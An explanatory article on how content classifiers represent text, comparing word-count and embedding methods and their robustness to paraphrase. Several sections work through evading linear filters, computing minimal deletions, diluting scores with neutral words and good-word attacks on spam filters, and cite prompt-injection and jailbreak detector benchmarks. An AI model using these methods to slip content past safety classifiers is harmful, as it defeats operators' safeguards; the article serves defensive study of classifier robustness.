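# Sparse and dense text representations in content classifiers: robustness to paraphrase and obfuscation

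## How a content classifier turns text into numbers

A content classifier is a program that decides whether to block a piece of text. E-mail providers use classifiers to filter spam, forums run them on comments, and AI companies place them around chatbots, where one may check the user's messages and another the model's replies. The program computes its decision from a list of numbers, called the text's representation, so it can use only the information that list preserves. Two texts with the same list get the same result, even if a reader would easily tell them apart. It matters more for safety that texts with the same meaning can have very different lists, because a classifier that blocks one may pass the other.

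A classifier can represent text as a sparse or dense vector (an ordered list of numbers). A sparse vector is long, with one position for each word or character sequence in the classifier's vocabulary, and nearly all of its positions hold zero. A dense vector, or embedding, contains a few hundred to a few thousand learned numbers, and no single position stands for a word.

### From text to verdict

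A classifier first normalises the text, or rewrites it in a standard form, for instance in all lowercase. It then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into a vector of fixed length, and computes a score from the vector. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier blocks the text or passes it to a human reviewer.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, for example, built detectors for prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a language model drop its operator's instructions. They normalise the text with NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces variant forms of a character, such as full-width letters, with the ordinary form, and they collapse repeated spaces. They keep punctuation and small common words because these may help detection. Their simplest detector counts words and pairs of adjacent words,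 using at most 20,000 terms. It then scores the text by logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. They set the threshold on 149 texts held out of training and fixed it before the final tests.

Splitting text into tokens can already discard some of it. *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, describes a default tokeniser that keeps only words of two or more letters, so it drops "a" and "I" before counting begins. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, usually use a subword tokeniser instead, which splits text into learned fragments so that an unknown word becomes several known pieces.

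### Counting words

The simplest way to turn a word into numbers is a one-hot vector. The classifier has a fixed vocabulary of V words in a set order. The vector for the i-th word has V positions, with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The sum of the one-hot vectors of all the words in a text is a bag-of-words vector, in which position i holds the number of times word i occurs.

Sentence A, "The doctor parked the car", and sentence B, "The physician parked the automobile", are both harmless. The columns below are the six different words they contain, in alphabetical order.

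| | automobile | car | doctor | parked | physician | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, word counts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, word counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, TF-IDF | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The lower rows show TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. Raw counts give most weight to words like "the", which say little about a text's subject. TF-IDF therefore multiplies each count by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer across the training documents. In the default version of scikit-learn, with n documents in all and df(t) of them containing the term t, the formulas are:

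tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

idf(t) = ln( (1 + n) / (1 + df(t)) ) + 1

Here tf(t, d) is the count of t in document d. If sentences A and B are the whole collection, n is 2. "The" and "parked" occur in both, so their factor is ln(3/3) + 1 = 1. The other four words occur in one sentence each, so their factor is ln(3/2) + 1, or about 1.41. Sentence A becomes (0, 1.41, 1.41, 1, 0, 2), and dividing by the length of that vector, 2.99, gives the row in the table. The factors can differ more in a larger collection. In a collection of 10,000 e-mails, a word found in all of them would still have a factor of 1, but a word found in ten would have a factor of about 7.8.

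Real vectors have far more than six positions. The scikit-learn documentation estimates that 10,000 short e-mails have a vocabulary of around 100,000 words. Each e-mail uses only 100 to 1,000 of them, so typically more than 99 percent of the positions in its vector are zero. Developers often trim the vocabulary. The TF-IDF model in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, drops any term found in only one training document or in more than 95 percent of them.

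A word missing from the vocabulary, called an out-of-vocabulary word, adds nothing to the vector. In the documentation's example, a program trained on four sentences about documents turns "Something completely new." into a row of zeros, the same vector that an empty text would get. The vector also doesn't record word order, so "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" have identical vectors, although one is a statement and the other a question. Developers can recover a little of the order with word n-grams, runs of n consecutive words that each get their own position in the vector. For example, the pair "is this" occurs only in the question. Developers can also count character n-grams, runs of n consecutive characters, instead of whole words.

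### Why synonyms look unrelated

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two that have no non-zero positions in common score 0.

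The cosine between the one-hot vectors of two different words is always zero. One vector has its 1 in position i and the other in position j, so at every position at least one of them holds a zero, and the product is zero. "Car" and "automobile" therefore score 0, just as "car" and "teaspoon" do. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the same pair of synonyms in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, to show that a sparse vector treats the two words as separate dimensions with no relation to each other.

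Synonyms also cause problems when comparing whole sentences. By word counts, sentences A and B have a cosine of 5/7, or 0.71, and all of it comes from "the" and "parked". "The doctor sold the car" describes a different event, but it shares more words with A, so its cosine with A is higher, at 6/7, or 0.86. TF-IDF makes the synonym problem slightly worse, lowering the cosine of A and B to 0.56, because it gives extra weight to rarer words, which are the ones that differ.

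### Dense vectors, from cheap to expensive

Dense representations build on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. Even simple counts show this pattern. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "cherry", "digital" and "information" occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. On those counts, "digital" and "information" have a cosine similarity of 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" have one of 0.018. When the counts cover a full vocabulary, each word's list is long and mostly zeros. Learned embeddings compress the same kind of information into far fewer numbers.

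The dense representation that takes the least computation is the static word vector, a fixed list of 50 to 1,000 numbers for each word. A program called word2vec learns these vectors by predicting whether a second word occurs near a given word, such as "apricot", in real text. Training moves the vector for "apricot" towards those of its real neighbours, such as "jam", and away from those of words drawn at random. After training, only the vectors are kept. GloVe and fastText are two other well-known sets; fastText also learns vectors for character n-grams, so it can build a vector for a word that was not in its training data. A simple way to represent a whole text is to average the vectors of its words. The average still ignores word order, but "car" and "automobile" now shift it in nearly the same direction. The scoring step also has less to learn, because a classifier needs only 300 weights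 for 300 dense numbers, compared with 50,000 for a 50,000-word vocabulary.

Sentence embeddings take more computation. A transformer processes the whole text and returns one vector for it, so the same word can contribute differently in different sentences. Developers often freeze the transformer, meaning they do not train it further, and fit only a logistic regression on top. Akinrele and Gowda do this with a small public model called BGE, which they keep frozen so that the result tests the embedding space itself. To make a fine-tuned encoder, the developer continues training the weights of a pretrained transformer, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, on examples labelled harmful or harmless, so the representation can adapt to the task.

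Guard models usually take the most compute to run. A guard model is a full language model trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe, so every check requires running a second language model. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known early example. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. The probe adds little compute if the chatbot has to process the prompt anyway, because the activations are already there. Running a language model just to produce them takes about as much compute as running a guard model.

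Using more computation does not reliably produce a better classifier. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compares 20 combinations of encoder and classifier on prompt injections that wait for a trigger, using 4,004 test documents. FastText beat the sentence embeddings, including BGE, with every classifier tested. However, the test documents came from the same source as the training set, which is the easiest condition for a method that relies on particular words. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a probe with a production guardrail at similar false-alarm rates (3.7 and 3.0 percent). The probe caught 31 percentage points more jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules, but it caught only 65 percent of plainly harmful conversational requests, while the guardrail caught 97 percent.

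### What keeps word counts in use

Jurafsky and Martin write that dense vectors do better than sparse ones in every language task, but TF-IDF is still used, mainly because it is fast and takes little memory. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) set out to shrink an encoder of 421 million parameters (learned numbers) and compared it with TF-IDF with logistic regression. The TF-IDF classifier took up about 2.3 MiB and needed 1.2 milliseconds per item. The smallest compressed encoder in the study's top tier took up 453 MiB, nearly 200 times as much. On six shared tasks, the TF-IDF classifier was also more accurate, at 89.9 percent against 84.2 percent for the fine-tuned encoder.

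That last result needs caution because the texts were synthetic, language models wrote the labels, and none of it was safety data. TF-IDF also had a separate classifier for each task, while the encoder had not been trained on two of the six tasks. The size and speed figures are more reliable. They may be reason enough for a service that checks every message to run a word-count filter first and use the slower model only for doubtful cases.

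Training time is a weaker argument against fine-tuned encoders than it used to be. Using 694 training texts, Akinrele and Gowda reran all their experiments, including those with fine-tuned encoders, in about 40 minutes on a laptop.

People can also read the weights. Each position in a TF-IDF vector, unlike in an embedding, corresponds to a known term, so an operator can list the terms that pushed a message over the threshold and check whether they are a sensible reason for the result. Because TF-IDF relies on wording alone, Akinrele and Gowda include it as a baseline to show how much the wording reveals about an attack. The method is also stable. In *PIDS-Bench*, which compares TF-IDF with fine-tuned DistilBERT and DeBERTa models, five training runs with different random seeds all produced the same TF-IDF classifier.

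### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a spam filter processes 200 test messages, half of them spam.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (100) | 10 | 90 |

The true positive rate is the share of spam that the filter catches, here 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, here 80 out of 90.

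The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate into one number. For spam it is 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 10 + 20), or 0.84. With harmless messages as the target, it is 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 20 + 10), or 0.86. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.85, and gives both classes equal weight however many texts each contains.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

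Neither macro-F1 nor ROC-AUC predicts how a filter will perform in service, because real traffic is far from balanced, unlike a balanced test set. If the filter from the table receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are spam, it catches 80 of the spam messages but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of its flags are wrong. If raising the threshold cuts the false positive rate to 1 percent and the filter then catches only 50 spam messages, it still flags 999 harmless ones, but that is a tenth as many, and an operator might be able to accept it.

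For this reason many studies report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that only, say, 1 percent of harmless texts are flagged, and measure what share of the harmful ones the classifier still catches. A detection rate means little without the fixed false positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests a fine-tuned classifier named Deepset that catches 99.8 percent of attacks but also flags 82.4 percent of harmless texts. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter that puts logistic regression on BGE embeddings, flags 5.4 percent of harmless prompts at its default threshold of 0.25. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would be 54,000 mistakes daily. When the operator suspects a certain type of structured attack, the paper recommends lowering the threshold to 0.03, which can only add to the false positives.

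The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Akinrele and Gowda test their classifiers in-distribution, on texts from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-distribution, on texts from other sources. In their main out-of-distribution test, DeBERTa and RoBERTa have nearly equal macro-F1 scores, 0.753 and 0.748, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent, RoBERTa detects 44 percent of the harmful prompts and DeBERTa 34 percent. These detection rates are less reliable than they look because the test contains only 384 harmless texts, so a 1 percent limit allows at most three false positives. The in-distribution test has only 40 harmless texts, so a single false positive is a rate of 2.5 percent.

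A classifier's measured false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are in the test. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a probe that follows signals through the layers of a language model, and reports an average false positive rate below 1.5 percent across seven collections of harmless prompts. The probe produced none on collections of code and school mathematics. It flagged between 2.9 and 6.1 percent of prompts, depending on the underlying model, in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that is probably the closest of the seven to what people type into a chatbot.

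### Three kinds of change

People trying to evade a classifier, and researchers testing for evasion, change the text in three broad ways. Paraphrasing, which looks the mildest, keeps the meaning but changes the words, as sentence B does with sentence A. Every token is an ordinary, correctly spelled word, so normalisation has nothing to repair, and robustness depends entirely on the representation.

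Character-level changes include misspellings, extra spaces or punctuation inside words, and letters swapped for ones that look alike. A person can usually still make out the message, but the tokeniser produces strings that are missing from the vocabulary, so a word-count classifier has nothing to count. Normalisation can help if it can map the altered characters back to the originals.

Encoding changes the whole message into another form, such as a cipher or a different language, and the result may share no words with the original. An encoded request is dangerous only if the chatbot behind the filter can decode it, so the risk depends as much on the chatbot's abilities as on the classifier's.

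## How a word-count classifier's score changes when words are replaced or added

Paraphrasing, misspelling and encoding a message all change its word-count vector in the same way, by reducing some counts to zero and possibly adding counts for words new to the message. Classifiers for such vectors usually compute a weighted sum of the counts, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how each changed word affects the score.

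### The score is a sum

In logistic regression, if wᵢ is the learned weight of term i and xᵢ is the number in position i of the text's vector, the score is:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

The constant b, called the bias, is the score of a text that contains no term from the vocabulary. The classifier then converts the score to a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), or, rearranged, s = ln( p / (1 − p) )

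The score is the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful. A score of 0 means even odds, and a word with a weight of 1.4 adds 1.4 to the score regardless of its position or the words around it.

Naive Bayes, the most popular method in the spam filters of the early 2000s, arrives at the same formula from word frequencies. It assumes that the words of a message occur independently of each other once we know whether the message is spam. Under that assumption the odds are a product:

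P(spam | text) / P(legitimate | text) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × the product, over all words in the text, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

Taking logarithms turns the naive Bayes product into a sum. The bias is ln( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ), and the weight of each word is ln( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ). A word four times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail gets a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39. A word equally frequent in both gets 0, and a word more frequent in legitimate mail gets a negative weight. Logistic regression differs from naive Bayes only in how it finds the weights. It adjusts them all together to fit the labels, while naive Bayes computes each one separately.

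Suppose a spam filter has a bias of −1.5 and gives "order" a weight of 0.5, "cheap" 1.4 and "pills" 2.1. If these were naive Bayes weights, about 18 percent of all mail would be spam, and "pills" would be about eight times as frequent in spam as in other mail. The message "Order cheap pills" scores −1.5 + 0.5 + 1.4 + 2.1 = 2.5.

| Words of the message found in the vocabulary | Score | Probability of spam |
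|---|---|---|
| order, cheap, pills | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| order, cheap | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| order | −1.0 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the sender has replaced "pills" with an out-of-vocabulary word, and in the third row, the sender has also replaced "cheap" with one. The score is the same whether the new words are synonyms, misspellings or nonsense, although a human reader might understand all three messages the same way.

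If the replacement is in the vocabulary, swapping word i for word j changes the score by wⱼ − wᵢ. A synonym that is also common in spam may therefore barely change the score. A synonym with a negative weight lowers the score more than deleting the word would.

### The fewest deletions that flip a decision

Call wᵢxᵢ the contribution of word i. If the filter blocks every message with a score above 0, a blocked message gets through once the deleted contributions add up to more than its score. To find the smallest number of deletions that can do this, sort the positive contributions from largest to smallest and add them up until the total exceeds s. In symbols, it is the smallest k for which

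c₁ + c₂ + ... + cₖ > s, where c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ ... are the positive contributions.

For "Order cheap pills", the largest contribution is 2.1, which is less than 2.5. The largest two add up to 3.5, so k is 2.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the deleted words are the ones that affect the score most. Someone rewording a message without knowing the weights would often need to change more words. But the words with large weights tend to name what the message is about, and a thorough paraphrase replaces those too.

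An operator can make the filter harder to evade by lowering the threshold. A probability threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a score of ln(0.25 / 0.75), or −1.10, so the filter would still block the message in the last row of the table, which scores −1.0. But it would also block every harmless message whose only vocabulary word is "order".

A logistic regression on a dense embedding also computes a weighted sum, but its weights alone are not enough to calculate how many words must change to alter the classification, because replacing one word can change every value in the embedding.

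### Dilution

The example so far gives each word present a value of 1. Many classifiers, including those that use scikit-learn's default TF-IDF, first divide the vector by its length so that long texts do not get extreme scores just because they contain more words. Added words then affect the score even if their weights are zero.

With binary features (1 for a word that is present, 0 for one that is absent), a message with m different words from the vocabulary has a vector of length √m. After scaling, each of those words has the value 1/√m. If W is the sum of their weights, the score is:

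s = b + W / √m

"Order cheap pills" has m = 3 and W = 4.0, so its score is 4.0 / 1.73 − 1.5 = 0.81. Adding six words of weight zero leaves W at 4.0 but raises m to 9, so the score falls to 4.0 / 3 − 1.5 = −0.17. The filter then lets the message through, even though it still contains "order", "cheap" and "pills". A filter trained on scaled vectors would probably have larger weights than this one, but adding the six words would still shrink W / √m by the same factor.

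Dilution can happen without an adversary, since a long, ordinary document reduces the contribution of a harmful sentence within it in the same way. Out-of-vocabulary words cause no dilution because they do not lengthen the vector. Neutral words also have no effect on naive Bayes or any other classifier that adds up unscaled counts. A sender can lower an unscaled score by adding words only if some of them have negative weights.

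Scaling also makes the deletion rule approximate, since removing one word raises the values of the remaining words. Finding the exact change requires recomputing the score after each deletion.

### Spammers and "good words"

Spammers were adding harmless words to their messages by the early 2000s, and researchers began to measure the effect. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then added 10 to 400 random words to one short spam message that both filters caught, making 1,000 versions at each length.

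CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also return "unsure", classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure when 100 common English words were added. After SpamBayes was trained on the original short message, the number classified as legitimate fell to 735, but with 200 common words added, all 1,000 versions passed as legitimate both before and after that training. Words drawn from a whole dictionary, many of them rare, were less effective: with 200 of them added, 269 versions got through. These tests used variations of a single message, so they show that the weakness exists but give little evidence of how often added words would have helped real spam get through.

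Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, worked at a much larger scale, training a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter (also called maximum entropy) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The filters had just under 290,000 features, including some from the message headers, and both had a false positive rate of 10 percent. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

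| Words added | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, best list | 898 | 845 |
| Words typical of legitimate mail, chosen without access to the filter, best list | 112 | 149 |
| Words chosen with the help of more than 60,000 test messages to the filter | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to both filters. By 2004 most e-mail was spam and much of it already contained random words, so an arbitrary word was more likely to raise a message's spam score than lower it. Wittel and Wu found otherwise with SpamBayes. Differences in training data may explain such conflicts, because a word's effect on the score depends on the mail a filter has learned from. Even filters with the same training data can respond differently: an attack using the same word list needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against logistic regression.

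At the same false positive rate, logistic regression missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could send test messages needed only a third as many words to defeat it, because single words could lower its score more. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that adding words totalling −1 would get the median blocked message through. On that scale, the most negative weight was −0.63 in the logistic regression filter and −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. When they retrained logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks that used test messages needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. In a brief trial, both filters were more vulnerable when the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 5 percent instead of 10 percent.

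### Retraining, and how it can go wrong

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. If spammers overuse a word, retraining raises its weight, so adding it no longer lowers a message's spam score.

One test of retraining used 10,000 messages split into halves. In the retraining half, words were added to each spam message one at a time until it passed the filter, up to a limit of 100 words. Before retraining, such attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 87 percent for naive Bayes and by more than 99 percent for logistic regression. After retraining, both filters blocked within about 1.4 percent of the amount they had blocked before any attack, and in most cases slightly more. The result was much the same whether or not the test messages contained added words.

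These figures are probably optimistic because the attacks before and after retraining drew on the same lists of 1,000 words, and Lowd and Meek chose how heavily to weight the new examples based on performance on the test data. The benefit lasts only if the operator can collect labelled examples and retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining can also make a filter misclassify legitimate mail. Suppose spammers add "meeting" and "report" to millions of messages, and users mark those messages as spam. Retraining on them raises the two words' spam weights, so an ordinary message about a meeting becomes more likely to end up in the spam folder. Researchers used the term "Bayesian poisoning" for attempts to mislead a filter with added words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which poisoning raised a filter's false positive rate.

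The paper reporting that experiment proposed two remedies. The filter could ignore common words, or it could move the spam probability of any word an attacker could easily guess towards 0.5. At 0.5 the odds are equal and their logarithm is 0, so the word would not count for or against a message. But in a classifier that scales its vectors, a word with zero weight still reduces the effect of the other words unless it is dropped from the vocabulary.

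### Training against the worst deletions

Retraining needs examples of the attack. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead tried to prepare a classifier for missing words before anyone removed them. They modified the support vector machine, or SVM, which computes the same linear score as logistic regression but learns its weights from a different measure of error called the hinge loss. If y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the hinge loss for one message is:

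loss = max(0, 1 − y × s)

The loss is zero once the message is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. An ordinary SVM minimises the total loss over the training messages plus a penalty on large weights. Globerson and Roweis calculate each message's loss as if an opponent had already deleted the K words that help most to classify it correctly:

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y × s + the sum of the K largest values of y × wᵢxᵢ)

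"Order cheap pills" has a score of 2.5 and an ordinary loss of zero, so this message does not lead an SVM to change any weight. With K = 1, the opponent deletes "pills", which lowers the score to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.6. Training can reduce that loss by giving "order" and "cheap" more weight, so that the score stays high enough without "pills". The opponent chooses the K most damaging deletions for each training message separately, so the deleted words can differ between messages.

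In an artificial test with 20 features, one far more informative than the rest, the ordinary SVM made more errors the more often that feature was missing from the test data. The robust version's error rate stayed roughly level. Globerson and Roweis also tested the classifiers on a public set of e-mail with 57 terms and a set from one author's mailbox with 185. On the public set, the robust classifier made fewer errors than the SVM even when no terms were deleted. On the mailbox set, it did better with up to 20 terms deleted. With more deleted, both classifiers were no better than always guessing the more common class.

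The spam tests used only 50 training messages, however, and an ordinary SVM trained on so few easily comes to depend on a few words by accident. The tests also followed the set-up of the paper's digit-image experiments, which removed features at random. They are therefore better evidence about words that happen to be absent, for instance because a writer chose a synonym, than about an opponent who picks the most damaging deletions.

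The method also requires a lot of computation. In the paper's formulation, the number of quantities to solve for grows with the number of messages times the number of terms. Globerson and Roweis considered the method feasible for about a thousand of each, but Hotmail's 500,000 messages and 290,000 features would make about 145 billion quantities.

### Spreading the weight evenly

A less resource-intensive approach is to keep the classifier from relying on a few heavily weighted words. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) looked for feature weightings that spread influence more evenly. The deletion rule shows why this could work. For example, two filters with a bias of −1.5 would both give a six-word message a score of 2.5 if its word weights added up to 4.0 in each filter.

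| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the six words | 3.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.67 each |
| Score after one deletion | −0.50 | 1.83 |
| Score after three deletions | −0.90 | 0.50 |
| Score after four deletions | −1.10 | −0.17 |
| Fewest deletions that flip the result | 1 | 4 |

Kolcz and Teo's measure of evenness runs from 0, when one word has all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equal in size. For d weights it is:

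E = 2 / (d − 1) × [ d − (S₁ + S₂ + ... + S_d) ]

Sₖ is the share of the total weight in the k largest weights, using absolute values throughout. Filter A's shares are 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, which add up to 5.25, so its evenness is 2/5 × (6 − 5.25), or 0.30. Filter B has an evenness of 1.

If a sender can add or remove at most k words, a linear classifier's score can change by at most k times its largest weight. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) use earlier results on optimisation under uncertainty to argue that the best protection against a sender who changes few words is to train with a penalty on the largest weight. This tends to push many weights towards the same small maximum. They tested an SVM with this penalty on a public collection of e-mail from 2007, using the 200 most informative terms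 and a simulated attacker who knew the filter completely. Its accuracy fell more slowly than a standard SVM's as the number of changed words grew.

Even weights make the filter more robust, but they leave few terms with zero weight, so the filter takes more memory and its decisions are harder to explain. Low memory use and explainability are two of the main reasons for using word counts. Demontis and colleagues therefore also tried a mixed penalty that sets many weights to zero and limits the largest of the rest. The resulting filter was somewhat less robust but used far fewer terms.

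Evenness alone is a poor guide to how many words a sender must change. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured robustness directly, as the fewest words that must be added or removed to get a spam message through, averaged over messages. They trained 200 linear classifiers on samples of the same 2007 e-mail and found almost no correlation between this number and evenness. They explain that evenness ignores which words occur in actual messages. A filter may have perfectly even weights over 500 terms and still be easy to defeat if a typical spam message contains only two of them. But if all 200 classifiers were trained the same way, their evenness may have varied too little for a correlation to appear, so the result does not rule out a benefit from the stronger penalty that Demontis and colleagues used.

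Zhang and colleagues cut their vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 with little loss of accuracy on unaltered mail, but earlier work had shown that a smaller vocabulary can make a filter's decision easier to change. Suppose a developer keeps "cheap" and drops "inexpensive" because the two words give nearly the same information. Accuracy on unaltered mail hardly changes, but a sender who replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" now removes that evidence from the vector.

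To make filters harder to evade, Zhang and colleagues choose words for both accuracy and the number of changes needed to get spam through. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, filters built this way caught about as much unaltered spam as filters built for accuracy alone, and significantly more altered spam. But an attacker who knew which words the filters used could defeat them almost every time by changing up to 20 words in a message. Classifiers that don't use word counts can also rely on single words. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that changing one word could often flip the decisions of fine-tuned classifiers built on BERT, an early pretrained transformer.

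### Words the filter has never seen

Robust training and even weights make better use of the vocabulary words that remain in a message, but they don't help with an out-of-vocabulary word, because it has no weight to adjust. If "purchase", "inexpensive" and "tablets" are all missing from the filter's vocabulary, the message "Purchase inexpensive tablets" scores −1.5, which is the bias alone and corresponds to a probability of 0.18. A harmless message containing only out-of-vocabulary words gets the same score, so no threshold could block one without blocking the other.

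Training against deletions has the same limit. It assumes that at most K words will be removed and that the remaining words will be enough to classify the message, but a full paraphrase can break both assumptions. A short message may contain only two or three words with large weights.

Retraining can add the missing words, but only after the filter has let some of the spam through and someone has labelled it. Lowd and Meek kept only features that occurred at least ten times in their training data, so under their rule a new word would have no effect until it had appeared in ten labelled messages. The classifier also has to learn each synonym separately, since learning a weight for "tablets" leaves the weight for "capsules" at zero.

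Counting character n-grams can help when a new word shares fragments with a known one, as a misspelling usually does, but "tablets" and "pills" share almost none. Until someone labels spam containing "tablets", a filter can treat the two words alike only by using information from outside its training examples, such as which words appear near each of them in ordinary text.

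## Requests rephrased in other words

Someone locked out of an online account might write "How do I reset a forgotten password" or "I can't remember my login and need a new one". A support agent would handle both messages the same way, but the messages share only the words "I" and "a". The first message contains seven different words and the second ten, each used once, so the cosine similarity of their word-count vectors is 2 / (√7 × √10), or 0.24.

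The 0.24 comes entirely from stop words, very common words such as "I", "a" and "my". Developers often remove these before counting, and the cosine then drops to 0. A classifier that has learned to recognise the first message by "reset", "forgotten" and "password" cannot recognise the second that way, because it contains none of those words.

### Patching the word counts

Stemming cuts off word endings so that different forms of a word share one position in the vector. It works well on mild rewording. With stop words removed, "Resetting forgotten passwords" shares only "forgotten" with the first message, which gives a cosine of 0.33. Stemming turns "resetting" into "reset" and "passwords" into "password", and the cosine rises to 1. But it doesn't help with the message about the login, which has no stem in common with the first. It can also merge words that have little to do with each other.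 For example, the widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers".

A synonym list replaces each word with one standard member of its group. If the list maps "login" to "password", the two messages, which have three and four words, share one word, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.29. A word-for-word list misses the other two matches because each pairs a word with a phrase: "forgotten" with "can't remember", and "reset" with "need a new one". Removing "can't" as a stop word leaves "remember", the opposite of "forgotten". Synonym lists also ignore context. A list that merges "pills" and "tablets" would help a spam filter recognise reworded drug adverts, but the filter would also count a tablet computer as medicine.

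Adding word n-grams lowers the similarity further. The two messages contain six and nine pairs of adjacent words, and none of the pairs match. A classifier that counts both words and pairs gets vectors with 13 and 19 non-zero positions. They still share only "I" and "a", so the cosine falls from 0.24 to 0.13. Changing one word in the middle of a sentence removes three features, the word itself and the two pairs that contained it.

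### Training an encoder on pairs of sentences

A sentence encoder learns from examples which sentences should have similar embeddings, so it doesn't need a synonym list. The usual method is contrastive training, which *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) applied to pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa.

The training data consist of pairs of sentences with the same or nearly the same meaning. The program takes a batch of N pairs and turns every sentence into a vector. It then compares the first sentence of each pair with the second sentences of all N pairs, and the true partner should come out closest. For pair i, the loss is:

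ℓᵢ = −ln( e^(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) )

Here hᵢ and hᵢ⁺ are the vectors of the two sentences in pair i, sim is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the second sentences of all N pairs. The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences between cosines.

In a batch of three pairs with τ = 0.1, the first sentence might have a cosine of 0.6 with its partner and 0.5 and 0.2 with the other two candidates. The fraction is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵ + e²), or 0.72, and the loss is 0.33. If training moves the cosines to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls below 0.01. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner out of N candidates, so the encoder is in effect solving a classification problem. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) describes the loss this way and uses it to train embeddings for ancient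 languages.

Training lowers the average loss by pulling partners together and pushing the other sentences in the batch away, much as word2vec does with single words. Without the pushing, the encoder could lower the loss by giving every text the same vector. If training works, the two password messages end up close together even though that pair was never in the training data.

The choice of training pairs matters a good deal. Gao and colleagues compared several sources of pairs by how well the resulting similarities ranked sentence pairs against human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Five million paraphrases made by machine translation scored 78.7. Encoding each sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, scored 82.5. The best score, 84.9, came from pairs in which a person had read one sentence and written another that must be true if the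 first is.

Gao and colleagues suggest that these pairs work well partly because they share fewer words. Their word overlap was 39 percent, compared with 55 percent for the machine-made paraphrases and 60 percent for duplicate questions from Quora. An encoder can match high-overlap pairs largely by their shared words, so it learns little about synonyms from them. By the same measure, the two password messages overlap by 24 percent, less than the typical pair in any of these collections.

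### One word that reverses the meaning

The other sentences in a random batch are usually about different subjects, so an encoder can often find the right partner by topic alone. Training then does little to make it give weight to a word like "not". To counter this, Gao and colleagues added hard negatives, which are wrong candidates chosen to be difficult. For each original sentence, their data also included a human-written sentence that must be false if the original is true. Adding these to the bottom of the fraction raised the score from 84.9 to 86.2.

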